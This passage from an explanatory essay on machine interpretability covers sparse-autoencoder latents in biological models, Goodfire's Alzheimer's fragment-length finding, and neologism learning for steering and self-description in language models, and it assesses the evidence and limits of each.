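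*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* (2026) comes closer to a test. It reports latents associated with heat resistance in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. These latents respond to chemical bonds already known to stabilise the proteins, and also to amino acids that nobody had linked to stability. To confirm the role of one of these amino acids, a laboratory could replace it and measure whether the protein unfolds at a lower temperature. Until then, the amino acids are candidates, which is also the study's term for them. If the test succeeds, the phrase "a stabilising amino acid at this position" will describe the finding adequately.

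Evo 2, a model trained on the genomes of many species, also has SAE latents that track known elements, such as the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes. These matches show that a model can recover biology from sequences alone, but they aren't examples of unnamed structure, because biologists had already named the elements. To show that a latent captures unnamed structure, someone would have to take one that matches no known element, use it to predict the result of an experiment, and then run the experiment.

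### An Alzheimer's signal that already had a name

In January 2026 Goodfire claimed to have made a new medical finding by studying a model's latents. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examines Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model that the company Prima Mente trained on human DNA and the chemical marks attached to it. A classifier built on Pleiades detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood.

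Goodfire trained an SAE on the model's last layer and estimated how much each latent affected the diagnosis. Nine latents accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with the length of the DNA fragments. Earlier research had led Goodfire to expect the chemical marks to matter most.

Goodfire then tested fragment length without the large model. It calculated seven statistics about length in each of 354 regions of the genome. Of these 2,478 measurements, it kept the 11 that were consistently useful in the training data from 81 people. A simple formula based on those 11 had an AUC of 0.78 on 25 people from a separate study. A formula based on the chemical marks reached only 0.55, and one based on the cells that the fragments came from reached 0.54.

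These numbers are very uncertain because they come from only 25 people. The 95% interval runs from 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and from 0.29 to 0.79 for the chemical marks, so the two overlap widely. The same formula didn't detect Parkinson's disease (AUC 0.51), which is some evidence that it doesn't simply detect general illness. But the biomarker is so far only Goodfire's own claim, and the company says fragment length could be a proxy for some difference in who took part or how the samples were collected. It is now testing larger groups.

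Goodfire has better evidence that the classifier uses fragment length than that Alzheimer's changes fragment length. Goodfire could name the structure as soon as it saw what the nine latents had in common, because cancer researchers already studied fragment lengths under the name "fragmentomics". The proposed link between fragment length and Alzheimer's was new.

### A record biased towards what people could learn

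In the chess study, one filter removed concepts that a weaker network couldn't learn from examples. The 97.6% it rejected may have included meaningless vectors, familiar concepts and real ones that are hard to teach, and the paper doesn't separate them. Schut and colleagues also looked only for concepts that a single sparse vector could represent, and chose some of the best players in the world as pupils. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, but these choices mean that the result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's latent space people could learn.

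Suppose a model has 1,000 real, unnamed structures, and people could learn 100 of them. If a filter lets through 80 of those 100 and only 20 of the other 900, people will learn 80% of the structures they are shown, even though they could have learned only 10% of all 1,000.

The medical and biological cases have other biases. Poplin, Gichoya and their colleagues noticed hidden cues because they already had records of sex and race to predict. They would have missed a cue for a property that hospitals don't record. Simon and Zou could check latents against Swiss-Prot only where experts had added annotations. Goodfire could turn nine latents into a simple test because all nine tracked something easy to measure.

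There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because a pattern stops counting as unnamed once someone explains it. If researchers found that the retinal networks rely on the angle of certain blood vessels, the case would become another example of a familiar property in an unexpected place. The cases that still look unnamed will always include some that nobody has studied for long enough.

In chess, researchers could reduce the first bias by testing the rejected concepts without pupils. They could add a concept's vector to the activations of a weaker version of AlphaZero, have it play several thousand games, and compare its results with those for random vectors and for vectors from ordinary positions. If adding the concept reliably led to more wins, the concept would be real and useful even if no grandmaster learned it.

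## New words for what a model represents

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles learned from examples, and nobody gave them words for the concepts. Chess players usually use terms like "fork" and "pin" to discuss ideas without explaining a complicated pattern every time. Hewitt and colleagues want people to build a similar vocabulary for AI systems by coining words for concepts that models have and people lack. They also propose a way to teach a model a new word. The words trained so far are often effective for controlling models, but nearly all of them stand for things English could already express.

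### Two overlapping sets of concepts

The proposal starts with two overlapping sets, the concepts that people have (H) and the concepts that a model has (M). An idea that AlphaZero uses and no chess player knows would be in M but outside H. A new word can be used to teach a model a human concept or to give people a way to refer to a machine concept.

The picture is a simplification. The overlap would probably be empty if only exact matches counted, so its size depends on how much mismatch we allow. H also varies from person to person. For example, the chess sense of "fork" is in a chess player's H but not in everyone's.

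### What makes a word worth coining

Hewitt and colleagues think a useful word has to meet three conditions:

- **The right level of abstraction.** "Thing" applies to almost everything and so says little, while an extremely specific word would hardly ever be useful. "Doomscroll" is fairly precise and "vibe" fairly vague, but both caught on.
- **Within reach.** The psychologist Lev Vygotsky described a zone of things that a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. A new word should refer to something in that zone.
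- **Able to combine with other words.** If a word stood for a model's own idea of a good answer, people could ask for answers that are good in that sense but short, and check whether they got them.

These conditions test whether a word is useful, not whether it names something real. "Exactly 32 tokens long" is easy to learn and combines well with other words, but it might be all that the lease, recipe and chess excerpts share. The second condition also favours machine concepts close to human ones, because it would exclude a real concept that nobody could learn even with help.

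### Teaching a model a word

The method, neologism learning, works like this:

1. Add a new token to the model's vocabulary. Its embedding can start as random numbers or as a copy of an existing word's embedding.
2. Write prompts that use the token in an ordinary sentence, such as "Give me a ~short answer". Pair each prompt with a preferred response that shows the concept and a rejected one that doesn't.
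3. Freeze the model, and adjust only the new embedding until the preferred responses become more likely relative to the rejected ones.
4. Use the word in new prompts.

In simplified form, the main part of a typical loss for step 3 is

L = −ln σ( β·[ ln(p(y₊)/p₀(y₊)) − ln(p(y₋)/p₀(y₋)) ] )

Here y₊ is the preferred response and y₋ the rejected one, p is the probability of a response under the model with the current embedding, and p₀ is the same probability before training. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the bracket affects the loss. Before training, the bracket is zero and L is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the embedding then doubles the probability of y₊ and halves that of y₋, the bracket becomes ln 4, and with β at 0.2 the loss falls to about 0.56.

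The rest of the model stays the same, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent from the prompt.

Hewitt and colleagues tried this with three new words in Gemma, a family of open models from Google. For the first, they replaced "ensure" with the new word in requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". On the test questions, Gemma never met the length limits when the request used "ensure", but it met them much more often when the request used the new word.

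They trained another word to make repeated answers more varied, then had Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69% chance of hitting a given number within 10 tries and over 99% within 40. Without the new word, Gemma mostly guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance even with 100 tries. The new word raised this chance substantially.

Only the word for "good" was meant to teach people a concept from the model. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma write several answers to each question and score them itself, then trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for "extremely good" answers, with the new word in place of "good", Gemma gave them an average score of 3.8 out of 5, and 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. When asked for an "extremely not good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma replied that it couldn't provide unsafe recipes.

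Refusals were often among the answers that Gemma scored lowest, so the word did reveal something about Gemma's standards. But anyone who read the scored answers could have noticed this, and "refusal" is already an English word. The scores also compare the new word only with its negation, so they don't show whether it works better than "good".

### Asking the model what its word means

In a follow-up, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven simple concepts in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model. Each word had 2,100 training examples. They measured its effect on 100 other questions as the share of a gap that it closed:

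gap closed = (score with the word − normal score) / (score of the training examples − normal score)

For example, Gemma's answers normally averaged 787 words, and the training examples for short answers averaged 90. A word that brought the average down to about 438 would close half the gap.

They then asked Gemma what each word meant. Gemma could often describe the style of answer that the word referred to, though it had seen only examples of that style. After learning one word from incorrect answers, it described such answers as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

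A description can be fluent but made up, so they tested each one by putting it into the prompt in place of the word, a method they call plug-in evaluation. For the longer descriptions, Gemma answered twelve questions about the word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into one instruction. They also asked Gemma for single-word synonyms and tested those the same way.

| Concept | Embedding started from | Gap closed by new word | By description | By best synonym |
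|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | "accurate" | 36% | 39% | 24% ("voluminous") |
| Short answers | "accurate" | 105% | 110% | 58% ("identical") |
| One sentence | "accurate" | 98% | 98% | 86% ("statement") |
| Frequent use of "like" | "single" | 103% | 32% | 5% ("single") |
| Flattery | "single" | 103% | 100% | 33% ("unparalleled") |
| Refusal | "single" | 95% | 76% | 44% ("nonfunctional") |
| Wrong answers | "single" | 103% | 127% | 24% ("tiny") |

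The descriptions did nearly as well as the words on average, closing 83% of the gap while the words closed 92%. But the test measures only one property of the answers. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with random words, strings of characters and misspellings. A judge model will rate such replies as very wrong, which could explain the 127%, but they differ from a well-written answer that gives the wrong capital of Australia. A stricter test would measure how likely Gemma is, when given the description, to produce the same answers it writes with the new word.

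The description for "like" raises another problem. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini based the instruction partly on how often Gemma used "like" while answering the questions. If so, part of the score came from Gemma's behaviour, not from Gemma's description of it.

The synonyms partly reflect where training started. Gemma listed "exact", "precise" and "accurate" for the short-answer word, whose embedding began as a copy of "accurate". It listed "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single" for the "like" word, which began as a copy of "single". Those words describe the starting point better than the concept. Training each word several times from unrelated starting points, and keeping only the descriptions that recur across runs, would help separate the effect of the concept from that of the starting point.

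*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about both papers, acknowledges that nobody has worked out when models can describe what they learned in this way.

### The "lack" answer

When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word for one-sentence answers, Gemma's output described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "no", "lack", "absence" and "void", among others. The prompt "Give me a lack answer" shortened Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to one sentence, even though "lack" had looked like a failed synonym. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same prompt reduced the median from 37 sentences to 4.

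The researchers call words like this machine-only synonyms because the words affect models in a way that people wouldn't expect. When asked for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, Gemma listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, one word at a time, and ended with "Repeat."

The effect depends on which odd word the request contains. "Record", which Gemma also offered as a synonym, left the number of sentences unchanged. Some shortening seems easy to cause, though, since even asking for a "detailed" answer made answers slightly shorter than usual.

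It is less clear that the meaning belongs only to machines. A person asked for a "lack answer" might well guess that something should be missing. Gemma and Gemini also both come from Google, so their agreement may reflect shared training. According to the blog post, "lack" describes the new word better than "single-sentence" does, because explicitly asking for one sentence doesn't produce the same terse tone. But "terse" is already an English word, so asking for a terse answer would be a fairer comparison. Gemma's use of "lack" is unfamiliar, but it refers to a familiar style.

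### Whether ordinary words would do

One objection to coining words is that a longer phrase in existing words would do. The reply is that long descriptions are cumbersome, but this shows only that a new word is convenient, not that it is necessary. Later experiments on models give mixed results.

In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) independently repeated the method on Mistral 7B. Their word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, compared with 94.8% for a plain English instruction. For answers suited to children, the word closed 69% and the instruction 86%. Using both words together closed only 23% of the gap for child-friendliness.

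Mistral also produced two words of its own, "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily", when the researchers asked about the child-friendly word. Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to write the new token, because it had rarely appeared in responses, so the words may not be names for machine concepts.

A trained word can work better than the ordinary word when a model has learned the ordinary word poorly. In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) trained a token using only definitions of "recasting", in which a language teacher repeats a pupil's sentence correctly without pointing out the mistake. They tested the token on answers by Uruguayan schoolchildren.

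| What the prompt contained | Recast when the pupil made a mistake | Corrected a pupil who had made none |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to correct | 23% | 8% |
| The word "recasting" | 17% | 70% |
| The trained token | 62% | 54% |
| The word and all the definitions | 94% | 90% |

The full definitions worked best on mistakes, so ordinary language was enough to convey the technique. But they made the model use the technique almost everywhere, and the model asked a follow-up question, as instructed, only 63% of the time, compared with 98% with the token. In another test, a token trained on definitions of "hallucinations" reduced made-up answers no more than the plain word did.

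An existing word can also help a model more than its definition does. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) gave several models three examples of the logical operation XOR, which outputs 1 if two bits differ. Adding the word "XOR" improved accuracy more than adding a description of the rule. For XNOR, which outputs 1 if the bits match, neither the word nor the description helped. "XOR" is about 15 times as common as "XNOR" in recent text, so the models had probably learned to associate a procedure with "XOR" but not with "XNOR".

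A word and its definition are therefore not interchangeable for a model. A person who has never seen the term XNOR can still apply its definition, though slowly. The models' failure to benefit from the description comes from how they use language and doesn't show that XNOR is hard to describe.

Words seem to combine better if training prepares them for it. In the follow-up by Hewitt and colleagues, words trained in a single sentence pattern scored 52% on requests for two concepts at once. Varying the sentences raised this to 76%. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) trains a separate token for "and". This token also works on combinations absent from its training, and the paper reports better control than with instructions alone.

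### Whether the gap will close by itself

Others object that new words will soon be unnecessary because models are becoming more like people. Language models used to write barely coherent paragraphs and now write competent essays and code, and further scaling might remove the remaining differences.

Hewitt and colleagues expect the reverse. They think adversarial examples will persist, and that systems better than people at a task will by definition know how to do things that people don't. The evidence that models increasingly agree on which items are similar doesn't settle the disagreement, because it mostly compares models with one another, and all models could learn the same concept without it being familiar to people.

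But greater skill doesn't always require new concepts. A chess program can beat a grandmaster by following familiar ideas ten moves further ahead. Its advantage would then be in calculation, and a new word wouldn't help anyone match it. Supporting the argument from superhuman performance therefore requires studies like the chess one, in which people improved after seeing examples, but with better controls.

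Some researchers would prefer a complete map of a model's circuits to a list of new words. Hewitt and colleagues compare such a map to that of the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped every connection in its nervous system, but the map alone hasn't given them a meaningful understanding of the animal. The two approaches are still compatible, because someone has to find a pattern before anyone can name it, and neologism learning begins with examples already collected.

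### Using a word without understanding it

Hewitt and colleagues count a new word as a success if it lets people communicate something useful to the model, such as a request that it then carries out. They concede that being able to refer to a concept isn't the same as understanding it. Someone could use a trained word without understanding the concept behind it, just as people can use a light switch without knowing anything about electricity.

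The clearest example is "likely", a word from the follow-up that was harder to train. Hewitt and colleagues use it for answers that are more probable under a Gemini model than a reference answer, by at least 0.03 nats per byte. (A nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits.) Over 1,000 bytes, that difference makes a text about ten trillion times more probable.

Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word and 28% with five examples in the prompt instead. When the request combined "likely" with short answers and plenty of numbers, the new words scored 0.48 and the examples 0.39, where 1 is complete success.

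"More probable according to Gemini" is short and exact, but most readers couldn't use it to pick out such answers. This makes "likely" closer to unnamed structure than "flattery" or "short" is. The plug-in results cover only the seven simple concepts, so they don't show whether Gemma could explain "likely" in terms people could use.

Self-description is the best available reply to this objection because it could turn a means of controlling the model into an explanation. However, the studies test it on models, not on people trying to sort new answers. If people couldn't sort them even after studying examples, the word would only be a way to control the model.

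### Existing structure or a new control

When training succeeds, the new embedding must rely on computations that the frozen model can already carry out. This doesn't show that the concept already existed in the model without a name, because a model can carry out many computations that nobody would call concepts.

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a single input vector for each text so that a frozen model would reproduce that text. With Llama-3.1-8B, this worked almost perfectly for up to 1,568 tokens from books, and for 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. The model had no prior concept of that random list, but training found an input that made the model produce it.

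A single embedding can hold much more than "answer briefly". In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) stored an average of 783 to 2,141 bits in one vector for the base version of Gemma 3 4B, depending on how they trained the vector. Choosing one word from a vocabulary of 20,000 takes about 14.3 bits, so that is enough to specify 55 to 150 words. A new word trained on short answers could also absorb their tone, layout and recurring phrases, which its label doesn't cover.

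An embedding's position doesn't show what it does. Tarasov and colleagues found that equally good vectors for the same text could be nearly at right angles to each other. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) reports that trained input vectors can solve a task almost as well as the best ones known, even when the ordinary words nearest to them describe a different or contradictory task.

Side effects are more informative. Tarasov and colleagues placed a vector trained to reproduce a text before that text, then asked the model multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy fell even though it could still read the original, and it almost lost the ability to answer when it had to write its answers out. They call this brittle steering. The words that Park and colleagues trained did little such damage when used one at a time, which suggests they work more like ordinary words.

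Sastre and Rosá trained one token on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower and another on a 35-page article about the "Austral Tower", a fictional landmark in Montevideo. With the Eiffel token, the model answered questions correctly, wrote summaries and made analogies. With the Austral token, it identified the subject as a famous tower associated with Montevideo but often gave made-up names, dates and heights.

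They conclude that a token can select a concept the model already has, but stores new facts unreliably. The comparison used ten prompts per tower, and 35 pages is far more text than anyone has fitted into one vector. Still, it shows how a trained word can draw on both sources. The model already had "tower", "landmark" and "Montevideo", and training combined them in a new way.

New words can also name procedures. Berthon and colleagues first taught a small model several operations on digits. One added 1 to each digit, and another replaced odd digits with 1 and even digits with 0. They then froze the model and trained a new word, made up of 20 tokens, for the reverse replacement, which turns 472 into 101. The model could get this result by adding 1 to each digit, giving 583, and then applying the replacement it already knew. They don't show that it did, but a new word needn't correspond to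 a single existing unit. The word also worked about 85% of the time when combined with an operation left out of its training, so it wasn't limited to memorised pairs.

To test whether a word depends on a particular structure, researchers would first have to identify the structure. Suppose they find the latent for the lease, recipe and chess texts, and train a word on answers that activate it. They could then switch off that latent while the word is in the prompt. If the word lost its effect, and switching off other latents of similar strength made little difference, the word would depend on that latent. If the word kept its effect, it would probably be producing the same answers in some other way.

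As a null model, the researchers could also train other words on arbitrary rules, such as beginning each answer with a word that has an even number of letters. If those words worked equally well on new questions, success in training would not be evidence that the model already had the lease concept.
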